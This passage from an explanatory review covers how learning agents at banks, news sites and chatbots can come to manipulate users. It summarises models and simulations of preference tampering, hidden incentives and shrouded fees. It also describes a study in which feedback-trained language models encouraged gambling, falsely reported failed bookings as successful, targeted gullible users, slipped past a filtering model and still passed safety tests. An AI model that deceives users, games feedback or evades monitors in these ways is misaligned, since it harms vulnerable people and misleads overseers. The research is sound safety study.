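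This is the incentive for user tampering, and it can exist without anyone at the bank intending it. A contextual bandit would keep showing A to this customer, although it would show B to anyone who was already inattentive, while a reinforcement learning agent can gain by starting with B. With a discount factor $\gamma$, starting with B gives a higher return over three visits when $\gamma + \gamma^2 > 10/9$, which requires a $\gamma$ above two-thirds. Theocharous and colleagues used 0.9. The arithmetic shows only that the incentive exists, and simulations are needed to test whether a learning agent would find the strategy.

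### When the agent can change what a person wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that an agent built to please its user can have the same incentive. Reinforcement learning usually uses one fixed reward function, but they use a family of functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's "cognitive state", meaning all the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she judges what happens. The agent's actions can change $\theta$, and the same event may score well under one $\theta$ and badly under another.

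Their main example is Bob, whose software can show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state he rates this at −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates more of the same at +100. Suppose the agent adds up his ratings as he makes them:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead. Bob's ratings sum to zero after two steps of influence and to 100 after three, which is when influencing him starts to pay. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks do roughly this sum, because each click comes from the person as she is at that moment.

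They also prove a general result for a person with two possible states, where one action moves her permanently from the first to the second. If her best possible long-run average rating is higher after the change than without it, an agent that looks far enough ahead will always make the change. The theorem assumes that the action always works, so it doesn't directly cover offer B, which works with probability 0.3. The same reasoning still applies, because the drawback of influencing her comes only once and the agent benefits repeatedly.

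Shortening the agent's horizon would remove the tampering in both examples, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can encourage other kinds of influence. For example, clickbait raises a person's engagement today but lowers her trust in later recommendations. An agent that plans only one step ahead always chooses it, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. According to the paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

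A designer could instead try to specify which of the person's evaluations the agent should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so, and all of them have a serious flaw.

| Objective | Which evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's own at each moment | The agent gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Her evaluation at the end, applied to the whole history | Nothing counts against influence that she ends up approving |
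| Initial reward | Her evaluation at the start | It can lock in old preferences, or make her miserable in pursuit of them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her own at each moment, provided the agent leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | The agent may have almost nothing left to do |
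| Myopic reward | Her evaluation of the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the agent can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | Every state she could reach must rate the agent at least as highly as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

A customer who hates debt may, after a year of offers, come to regard a permanent overdraft as normal. The agent has then served her final preferences well and her initial ones badly, and most people would probably judge it by the initial ones. But another customer may start out afraid of all investment and learn, with the bank's help, that a pension fund suits her. An agent that served only her initial preferences would have kept her money in cash.

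Acting on a person's initial preferences can also produce an outcome they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would be unhappy and want to stop. An agent that maximised his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

More data wouldn't settle which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues assume complete knowledge of every possible evaluation and still find no neat answer. They also note that retelling Bob's story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. The numbers for someone drawn into gambling could match those for someone who learns to enjoy saving. Telling the two cases apart requires a judgement about which changes are legitimate, and the bank has an interest in the outcome of that judgement.

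ParetoUD requires every version of the customer to agree. This requirement would avoid this judgement and rule out the permanent overdraft, but it would also rule out much useful advice. Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless "cautiously optimistic", because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### A well-meaning firm that trusts behaviour

Even if a person's preferences never change, her behaviour can be a poor guide to them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host might refill the bowl, even though the guest would much rather have it moved out of reach.

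Kleinberg and colleagues model a person looking at one item after another on an online platform. An impulsive "system 1" reacts to the latest item, and a forward-looking "system 2" weighs up the whole visit. The researchers treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, so in effect they privilege one reward over the other.

Each item is worth $v$ to system 2 until she has had enough. After any item there is a probability $q$ that she still wants more. Every item also uses up time worth $W$ to her elsewhere. Once she has had enough she would like to leave, but each item has a probability $p$ of appealing to system 1, in which case she goes on to the next one anyway. They call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content. If she visits at all, the expected value of the visit and the expected number of items are

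$$E[S] = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} .$$

Suppose $v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$. With no moreishness ($p = 0$), the user looks at two items on average and the visit is worth 4 to her. At $p = 0.5$ she looks at three, and the visit is worth 3. At $p = 0.8$ she looks at six, and the visit is worth nothing. If $p$ rises any further, visiting would leave her worse off, so she stops coming and the average drops from six items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only $p$, maximising the number of items always leaves the user with zero value.

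The platform could instead have kept $p$ at zero and raised $q$ to five-sixths by finding content that stays interesting for longer. She would again have looked at six items, but the visit would have been worth 12. This platform wants to make its users happy, so a firm can cause the problem without any conflict of interest, by assuming that people want more of whatever they do a lot.

Kleinberg and colleagues also say that engagement is a good guide if none of the content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. A bank's pages on savings accounts may come close to meeting these conditions, but a feed of trading tips probably doesn't. Engagement can also mislead for a reason unrelated to impulse. People spend longer on worse material when it takes them longer to get what they came for, as with a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

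Surveys can help tell these cases apart. If reported satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, and the platform could help people stop sooner. Checking for this pattern takes far fewer survey responses than training an agent on them would.

The model is too optimistic in one respect when applied to a bank. It assumes that users correctly predict their own weakness and stay away when a visit isn't worth it, so their average payoff can't fall below zero. The inattentive customer in the two-offer example lacks this foresight. A borrower who regrets a loan also still owes the money after she deletes the app.

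### A robo-adviser that works for the investor

Learning from behaviour works much better when the agent's reward is the customer's own benefit and her mistakes cancel out. In *Robo-advising*, Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019) model software that invests a client's money and must learn how much risk she wants to take. Most firms ask her in a questionnaire. The paper cites an experiment in which six standard questionnaires gave the same investor inconsistent ratings, which is a reason to learn from her choices instead.

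Each month the adviser either picks a portfolio for the investor or asks her to pick one. She values a portfolio with return $X$ at

$$u = E[X] - \theta \, \mathrm{Var}[X] ,$$

where $\theta$ now stands for her aversion to risk. If shares return $\mu$ on average with standard deviation $\sigma$, and safe government debt returns $r$, the best proportion to hold in shares is

$$w = \frac{\mu - r}{2\theta\sigma^2} .$$

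The adviser can also use this formula to infer an investor's $\theta$ from how much of her money she puts in shares. In the paper's medium-volatility market, shares return 0.875% a month with a standard deviation of 4%, and safe debt returns 0.2%. An investor who puts half of her money in shares in this market has a $\theta$ of about 4.2.

The customer also makes mistakes. In the main simulations, each choice she makes reflects a $\theta$ up to 3 points above or below her true one. Someone with a true $\theta$ of 5.2 should hold about 41% in shares, but might choose anything from 26% to 96%. The adviser therefore asks several times and averages the answers.

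Alsabah and colleagues assume that the investor spends an hour on research each time the adviser asks her to make a choice. At the median American household income, that hour is worth $29.51, or 0.08% of the $37,500 they assume the average account holds. The adviser asks five times in each of three kinds of market, which takes about 15 hours of the investor's time, worth $440. An investor who chose for herself every month for ten years would spend 120 hours, worth about $3,500.

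In 10,000 simulated runs, the adviser's yearly results came close to those of an all-knowing adviser within two years, far faster than the paper's mathematics guarantees. Under one of its worst-case formulas, identifying $\theta$ to the nearest tenth with 95% confidence would take about 25,000 choices in each kind of market, given these mistakes. Five answers leave a sizeable error in $\theta$, but the error apparently barely affects the investor's results. Asking more often lowered the early results and improved the later ones.

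The adviser beat the investor even when the investor's own time cost nothing, because averaging her choices removed many of her mistakes. This result depends on her being right on average. If she always takes too much risk, the average will contain the same bias. Alsabah and colleagues write that they could easily extend the analysis to such an investor, but the adviser would then have to learn the size of the bias from something other than her choices.

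The line between a preference and a mistake is also less clear in practice than in the model. Clients of Betterment, a large robo-adviser, tend to take more risk after markets have done well. Alsabah and colleagues allow for this by giving the investor a different $\theta$ in each kind of market, and the adviser respects each one. Someone else might see the same behaviour as a mistake, chasing the market, and try to correct it.

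The good result comes mostly from the adviser's objective, which is the investor's utility minus the cost of her time. The adviser earns no commission, and nothing it does changes her preferences. If commission were part of the reward, the same estimate of $\theta$ would show which clients were likely to accept an expensive, risky fund.

### Competition and hidden prices

Competition can fail to protect the inattentive customer. Many economists would expect it to protect her, because a rival bank could warn her about offer B and win her business with offer A. But the first bank can pay her a welcome gift of up to £5 out of B's income, while the rival can pay at most £2 out of A's. If she compares only the gifts, she takes B and ends up £25 worse off instead of £30, because competition returns the bank's profit to her but most of her loss was never profit.

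The warning may not work either. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why with the example of a hotel. A room costs Hilton $100 to provide, and guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost Hilton nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and tells everyone about Hilton's. A guest who hears this can still stay at Hilton and avoid the extras, for a total cost of $90 including $10 of inconvenience, so Transparent gains no customers by informing them. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and apply it to bank accounts that come with a gift and unadvertised fees.

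Their general condition has three parts. Let $\alpha$ be the share of customers who are naive about the extra fee, $\bar p$ the highest fee the firm can charge, and $e$ the cost of avoiding it. Competing firms use the expected fee income to cut the advertised price by $\alpha \bar p$. An informed customer gets this discount and pays $e$, so she prefers the firm with the hidden fee as long as $\alpha \bar p > e$. Hidden prices therefore survive when

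$$\alpha > \frac{e}{\bar p} .$$

With the hotel's figures, the threshold is half of guests being naive. If 60% are naive, Hilton advertises $88. Informed guests pay $98, including the inconvenience, and naive guests pay $108. Transparent's price of $100 attracts neither group, because informed guests pay less at Hilton and naive guests compare $100 with the advertised $88. If only 40% are naive, Hilton has to advertise $92. Informed guests would then pay $102 at Hilton, so they prefer Transparent, and revealing the fee becomes worthwhile.

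Competition works in this model when there are few naive customers, or when avoiding the fee takes a lot of effort relative to its size. Gabaix and Laibson add that firms have more reason to reveal extras when customers differ in which ones they want, and that consumer magazines can help educate customers. But a rival is less likely to educate customers if it has to pay for the advertising, or if its warning makes people think only about its own fees.

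The hotels can't tell naive guests from informed ones, so they have to offer both the same price. A customer model can remove that limit. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) studies firms that base their offers on outside information about how naive a customer is. It finds that this information makes both monopolists and competing firms more willing to create waste to exploit a customer's mistakes. An earlier draft on the same question, *Using Information about Naivete to Price Discriminate* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2014), reports that in comparable markets with rational customers, better information for sellers always raises total welfare.

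The result depends on where the waste arises. In the hotel example, the only waste is the effort informed guests spend avoiding the extras. If every hotel could recognise both kinds of guest, hotels competing for naive guests would advertise $80 and collect $20 in extras, and those competing for informed guests would charge $100 with no hidden extras. Everyone would pay $100, which saves each naive guest $8, and nobody would waste effort. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* likewise finds that perfect knowledge maximises welfare when only trades with informed customers are distorted, though imperfect knowledge often lowers welfare even then. If only trades with naive customers are distorted, knowing who they are does not change total welfare.

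The worrying case is credit. In the paper's main example, lenders lend more than is good for society because larger loans increase the interest that naive borrowers don't expect to pay. In the abstract of a talk on this work, Koszegi and Heidhues state that giving lenders better information about how impatient borrowers are, or how naive borrowers are about their own impatience, always lowers welfare in this model. Offer B is closer to the credit case than to the hotel case because it leaves the bank and the customer worse off in total than Offer A does, whichever kind of customer takes it.

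The good outcome for hotel guests also required every hotel to know who was naive. A bank usually learns this from its own customers' records, which its rivals don't have. In a working paper, Johnen (2015) finds that competition is weaker when firms learn this way, and that disclosing the information to all firms would make consumers better off. That policy would be uncomfortable, because it would in effect give every lender a list of the people who misread loan terms. It would also do little for someone who takes offer B, because even the strongest competition could give her back only £5.

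### Customers who learn

People who pay a fee a few times may learn to avoid it. Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to allow for this. Suppose informed customers face the fee $T_S$ times, while naive ones pay it $T_{MM}$ times, realise what is happening, and then avoid it $T_{MS}$ times. Hidden prices now survive if

$$\alpha > \frac{e}{\bar p} \cdot \frac{\max(T_S,\; T_{MM} + T_{MS})}{T_{MM}} .$$

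If a bank fee is £20 and avoiding it takes £2 worth of trouble, the condition holds once 10% of customers are naive, assuming they never learn. If everyone faces the fee 12 times and naive customers pay it three times before they learn, the threshold rises to 40%. If they learn after one payment, it rises to 120%, so the condition can't hold.

Learning therefore works when the same charge comes up often and people notice it quickly. It does little for someone choosing a mortgage, who may choose badly once and pay for it for decades. Gabaix and Laibson list other limits on learning: new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new fees. They consider the new fees the most important. An adaptive agent could make this problem worse, because it can try a new offer as soon as customers stop responding to the old one.

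In the three-visit example, the bank loses its incentive to tamper only if nearly nine in ten customers learn from a single bad offer. Suppose an inattentive customer who takes B notices her loss and becomes attentive again with probability $\ell$. Starting with B then earns the bank $6.80 - 0.90\ell$, which is more than £6 unless $\ell$ is above 0.89.

### Reputation and the customers who leave

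A firm that expects to be in business for years has a reason to keep its customers' trust. Gabaix and Laibson cite Ayres and Nalebuff's argument that some firms charge high hidden fees because they are short-sighted themselves, and would earn more from low fees and a good reputation. Clickbait also comes from short-sightedness, since an agent that looks far enough ahead stops using it.

The two-offer example shows how strongly customers must react before the bank gives up offer B. Suppose that an inattentive customer who gets B leaves the bank with probability $d$, and that her future business is worth $V$ to the bank if she stays. Offer B earns the bank £3 more today but loses it $dV$ in expected future business, so the bank gives B up only when $dV$ is above £3. If half of these customers leave, the future business of each must be worth more than £6, and if one in ten leaves, more than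 £30.

The agent also has to take that future business into account. An agent that maximises clicks or this quarter's income won't, even if the reputation argument holds for the bank as a whole. The customer has to connect her loss with the offer too, but someone who pays a late fee may well blame her own carelessness and stay with the bank.

A user's departure can also come too late to warn the firm. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, engagement keeps rising as the content becomes harder to stop consuming, until the user quits. A firm that tracks only engagement would therefore see its highest figures just before losing the user.

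A customer model can further weaken reputation as a check on the bank, because the bank can use it to choose who gets the bad offer. With the perfect model, four customers in five see only A, gain £10 each, and can honestly recommend the bank to their friends. A journalist who tests the bank's site and reads the terms carefully will probably see A too.

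## Simulations with learning agents and artificial customers

In the three-visit example, a bank earns more if it first makes an attentive customer inattentive, but an agent would have to discover this by trial and error. Researchers test whether agents make such discoveries by letting them learn on simulated people, since experiments that might harm real people would be hard to justify. Most of this work concerns news sites and chatbots, but the agents pursue clicks or good ratings much as a bank's agent would.

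### A diagram of the incentive

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a formal account of user tampering that starts from a causal influence diagram. Arrows in the diagram show what affects what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else. In their diagram of a news recommender, $A_x$ is the article the agent recommends at step $x$, $S_x$ is its record of what the user has clicked on, and $R_x$ is the reward.

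A diagram with only these parts would leave out the user's reasons for clicking. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The agent has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to read an article on national politics next. The full diagram therefore includes the user's hidden interests, $\theta^T_x$, which affect the next click and which the agent's recommendations may change. This creates a second route from decision to reward:

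$$A_x \to \theta^T_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1} .$$

Where this path exists, the agent may be able to raise its reward by changing the user's interests. The diagram also fits a bank's agent if $\theta^T$ is the customer's attitude to debt and $S$ is her account history.

The path shows only that tampering is possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the agent can raise its reward by changing the user's interests. To define when an agent actually tampers, they imagine training the same agent in a world where recommendations can't affect anyone's interests. The agent is tampering if its real policy makes a different recommendation in any situation than the policy learned in that imagined world.

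This definition of tampering identifies agents that use their influence over people, even if the influence is helpful. For example, a bank's agent would be tampering if it explained pensions to a nervous saver because she would then accept more offers, or if it avoided clickbait to keep her trust.

### What the simulated recommender learned

In the simulation, the agent recommends 30 articles to each user, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It observes only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked on.

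There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others, and the "strong right" user does the reverse. Two moderates have weaker leanings, and a centrist clicks on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the rest.

The researchers gave the left-wing and right-wing users a weakness that makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles each time they see one from the opposing side. The simulation multiplies the probability of a click by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps the probability at 75%. This rule is based on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can make social media users more partisan, though Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their version as greatly simplified.

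Suppose the factor is always 1.1. An agent that shows the strong-left user 30 left-wing articles can expect 12 clicks. If it shows her seven right-wing articles first, it can expect 0.7 clicks from those, but she will then click on 75% of left-wing articles. Showing her 23 left-wing articles after that adds about 17 clicks, for a total of nearly 18.

The agent used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that large platforms usually combine with neural networks. Kasirzadeh and Evans left out the neural network because plain Q-learning provably approaches the best policy. With a neural network, the agent might have learned a harmless policy only because it failed to find a more rewarding one.

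The agent learned to tamper with every user except the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their leanings. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although these got few clicks, and in the second half it mostly recommended left-wing ones. It did the opposite with right-wing users. The centrist, whom it couldn't influence, got articles that suited her existing tastes. Retraining produced much the same policy each time, and the agent also used it on partisan users whose profiles were not in the training data.

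The simulation is good evidence that an agent can discover a harmful strategy that nobody programmed. But the researchers did program the weakness that the strategy exploits, and linked it to one easily identified kind of article. Real people react less predictably, and their interests also change for reasons unrelated to the agent, so the simulation doesn't show how often an agent would find a usable weakness in real people.

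A cruder policy earned similar rewards. It picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stayed with the source that had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this to mean that the agent tampered even though it could have earned about as much with a policy that didn't depend on tampering. They acknowledge that the cruder policy could polarise a few users by chance, but this matters more than they suggest. About a third of its first ten articles came from the opposing side. With a factor of 1.1, those articles would raise the strong-left user's expected clicks from 10 to about 13. The policy's score therefore doesn't show how much an agent could earn without changing any users.

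### Why fixes for reward tampering do not carry over

Researchers had already proposed fixes for a similar problem called reward-function tampering, in which an agent interferes with how its own reward is calculated. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these fixes fail when the agent influences a person instead.

In reward-function tampering, the agent has only an estimate of the correct standard for judging results, and it can gain by distorting that estimate. Its actions cannot change the standard itself. Three proposed designs remove the incentive to distort the estimate, but they all assume that the standard has no effect on what the agent observes next.

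A user's interests don't fit this description. Recommendations can change them, so there is no fixed standard to protect. The user's interests also affect what they click on next, and the agent can't learn without a record of those clicks. If a designer removed that record, using reinforcement learning would be pointless.

A fourth design could carry over in principle. The firm would build a model of the user's interests at the start, then reward the agent for the clicks this model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. Changing the user would then not increase the agent's reward. But if she became interested in politics through her friends, the agent would ignore her new interest. The initial reward described by Carroll and colleagues has the same weakness. Updating the model from her later clicks would fix this but would restore the incentive to change her.

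Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest researching a combined system. The part that represents the user would not use reinforcement learning, while the parts that represent other interests, such as those of authors or society, could plan ahead. This would be harder to apply at a bank, where the most powerful other interest is the bank's own income, and planning ahead for that income makes tampering worthwhile.

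### Short-sighted agents that behave as if they planned ahead

Even the simpler approach of building an agent that counts only the next click can fail, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change that an algorithm causes in the people or data it later deals with. For example, a recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better, making users more predictable, or driving away those who are hard to predict.

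Driving people away can leave a bank with customers who are easier to exploit on average, even if nobody's preferences change. If customers who compare offers leave and those who accept whatever they are shown stay, misleading the average customer becomes more profitable.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. To see what might reveal one, they used a simple game in which one of the two choices lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now but raises its next reward by 1, just as the bank gives up £1 on offer B to earn more later. An agent that counts only the current round's reward should never make that choice.

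Basic learners behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Each copy still optimized only its score for the current round, but copies that happened to invest scored higher in later rounds and were kept. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often ended up investing.

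A bank could create the same effect through ordinary product testing. If it tries several versions of a short-sighted agent and keeps the one that earns the most over a quarter, it selects for any behavior that raises later earnings, including behavior that changes its customers.

Even without selection, Q-learning with no weight on future rewards failed in three of five runs, choosing to invest 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous choice but had no record of it. It therefore mostly invested right after a previous investment, when rewards were higher, and credited the current choice with the benefit of the previous one. A contextual bandit with a full record of past offers would be less likely to make this mistake, but real records have gaps.

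As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the agents through copies of the environment, so that each investment benefited an agent other than the one that made it. This worked well in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender. There, seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training improved the agent's predictions faster, but it also sped up the changes in readers' interests and in who used the service. The readership typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

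The simulation was designed to produce some change under any method, so the evidence is the difference between methods. That difference appeared only among agents more than 60% accurate. An agent could therefore pass a safety test while its accuracy is low and start to cause this kind of change after it improves.

### Language models that learn from users' ratings

All these agents chose from a short list of options, but an agent that writes its own replies has many more ways to win approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round it held many short conversations with a second language model, which played the user and rated each reply from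 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process.

They used four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations.

| Setting | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as over-spending or gambling | To encourage the habit |
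| Booking assistance | No mention that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A pleasant experience after trying something risky, such as gambling | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of taking medicines from work and selling them to buy more tickets. The trained model approved of the plan and compared it to a temporary loan. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

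Booking assistance is the closest of these settings to online banking. The user can't see what the software has done and has to trust the agent's report, just like a customer who asks a bank's agent to cancel a card or dispute a payment.

The study is better evidence of exploitation than of user tampering. The model exploited weaknesses that users already had, so Williams and colleagues call its behaviour "feedback gaming". It also had only one or two replies to act in. When the researchers tried up to ten replies, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The results therefore don't show whether a language model would learn to change someone gradually.

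### Finding the vulnerable 2%

Many people would not want a therapist to encourage their gambling, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues divided users into "gameable" ones, who rated harmful encouragement highly, and others who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' habits while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

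It could recognise gameable users from stored profiles, which described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In follow-up tests, half of the users were gameable and the researchers varied the clues:

- With no profile but clear hints in the user's message, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- With only faint hints, it had difficulty telling users apart from one message but no trouble over two turns.
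- With identical opening messages, it had to find out during the conversation. Its behaviour was harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.
- When the only difference was a liking for red or for blue, it again learned faster than it had from the descriptions of gullible users.

The colour test suggests that a bank can't prevent targeting just by deleting labels such as "vulnerable" from its customer models. The agent doesn't need a concept of vulnerability, because it can use any trait that correlates with profitable reactions, such as the time of day when someone logs in.

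However, the 2% result probably depends on clear clues about which users are gameable. In the test with identical openings, about four in five harmful conversations were with gameable users. If the model made the same errors when only 2% of users were gameable, that proportion would fall to about 7%. Most of its harmful replies would then get poor ratings, and those ratings would discourage such replies. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to depend on the mix of users. A small group is therefore most at risk when the agent has good evidence of who belongs to it. A bank with years of account records has far more evidence than a chatbot talking to a stranger.

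### What happened to the safeguards

One safeguard was to add examples from standard safety datasets to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They improved the model's scores on public safety tests, however, which could lead a company to believe wrongly that the model was safe.

The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The filter often missed this, although the researchers had shown it the failed bookings and told it that hiding errors was deceptive.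 In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

Public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change after the harmful training. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from those of the original model. A supervisor who tested a bank's agent with typical customers could get the same reassuring result. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, but usually only the firm can access them.

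The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide either. When the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

A more recent paper, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), suggests that safety training has less uniform effects. It uses similar settings with a newer small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reports that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on how the environment is designed. Both studies used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so a bank can't assume that its own agent would respond to these safeguards in the same way.

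### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Williams and colleagues did not test their models on real users, which would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They argue that their conclusions hold even if only a small minority of people would reward harmful replies. This reasonably supports the claim that such behaviour can emerge, but it doesn't show how many people would be at risk. The researchers also acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool consistently fails, and users who take a harmful action have a good experience afterwards.

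Researchers now commonly use language models to play users. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommender systems, describes their use in training and lists fidelity as an issue. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated conversations with real ones and found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the AI, whereas real users were less so. The simulated users became highly agreeable in their first response and grew more so, while real people changed only slightly. An agent that trains on such users may learn to overestimate how well pressure works. This problem applies most to the booking and action-advice settings, where the simulated user wrote replies, and less to the therapy setting, where it only rated a single answer.

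A simulated customer who never leaves would be a bigger problem for research on sales. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a comparison with real purchases titled "Simulated customers never walk away". The risk of losing customers is one of the few things that might stop a bank from making offer B, so a simulation without that risk would make harmful offers look more profitable than they are.

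Simulations can also understate harm, because real customers may be tired, ashamed or desperate for money in ways that a language model fails to imitate. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing simulators largely overlook the psychological causes of behaviour, and they use 516 psychotherapy cases to build one that models them. In a study, 30 mental-health professionals and trainees gave it the highest average rating for authenticity. It also exposed safety failures in long conversations with vulnerable users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that models trained to act as users match human behaviour better than assistant models told to play the part. Williams and colleagues used assistant models, so their simulated users may have been too easy or too hard to manipulate.

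### A simulated credit card market

Researchers at the British bank NatWest and University College London based their simulated customers on financial data. Hamill, Khraishi and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Based Modelling of Credit Card Promotions*, simulated 30,000 customers and three lenders over ten years, using mostly British data from 2019 and 2020. Each month, customers can apply for a card, spend on it or repay it. For someone without a card, the probability of applying is

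$$P = \max\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.001(X-I)}},\; 0.08\right),$$

where $X$ is yearly spending and $I$ is yearly income, both in pounds. Someone who spends £1,000 more than she earns has a 73% chance of applying each month, while someone who saves £3,000 a year has the minimum chance of 8%.

The artificial customers make mistakes at rates taken from studies of real cardholders. They make what the researchers call the rational choice in about 60% of card applications and choose a card at random in the rest. When repaying several cards, 15% of them start with the one that charges the most interest, 10% start with the one that charges the least, and the others follow no particular order.

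The simulated market resembled the real one fairly well. The average account balance was £1,879, compared with £1,720 in reality, and 32% of customers paid interest, compared with 36%. Across eight such measures, the average error was about 15%. The model also roughly reproduced the growth of Virgin Money's credit card business.

Hamill and colleagues simulate lenders whose interest-free periods are set in advance, and compare their profits and market shares. No agent learns in this simulation, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work. When rivals offered no promotion, 12 interest-free months gave the lender its highest profit, while 48 months gave it the largest market share and the lowest profit. When a rival did run a promotion, offering a longer one was more profitable. A lender offering 12 months made 13.5% more profit than a rival offering six.

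The researchers also report what happened to customers when only one lender ran a promotion:

| Interest-free period | Average total balance | Average interest paid over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | £3,846 | £2,980 |
| 12 months | £3,880 | £2,990 |
| 48 months | £3,909 | £2,740 |

The promotion that earned the most for the lender saved customers nothing on average, while the longest one saved them £240. In the comparison, customer debt counts against a promotion only when someone defaults and the lender loses the balance. Hamill and colleagues note that promotions could increase people's debts, but they found no significant rise in default risk because the proportion of accounts with missed payments stayed at about 2%.

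That last finding follows largely from how the simulation models repayment. With the published settings, each customer can repay £1,700 a month plus 2.4 pence per point of credit score. A customer with a score of 600 can therefore repay £1,714, and one with a score of 800 can repay £1,719, regardless of what they earn or owe. The minimum payment is only 2.5% of the balance, so practically everyone can afford it, and customers miss payments almost entirely by chance. The model therefore can't show whether a promotion would push a customer into debt they can't repay.

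A bank that trained an agent in this market would have the same problem. The agent could never learn which offers cause hardship, because no customer there can run out of money. It would also have no opportunity for user tampering, because its offers can't change the rules that govern spending and repayment. If the agent behaved harmlessly in the simulation, the bank would have no reason to expect it to be harmless with real customers.

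## Tests of language-model agents that advise or sell

Williams and colleagues had to train a language model for several rounds before it encouraged people to gamble. A firm can create a conflict of interest much more easily by adding a line to the system prompt that names the products it wants to sell. The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions to the model, and customers normally don't see it. Researchers now test ready-made models by adding such a line and counting how often the model favours the seller.

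### What firms have deployed

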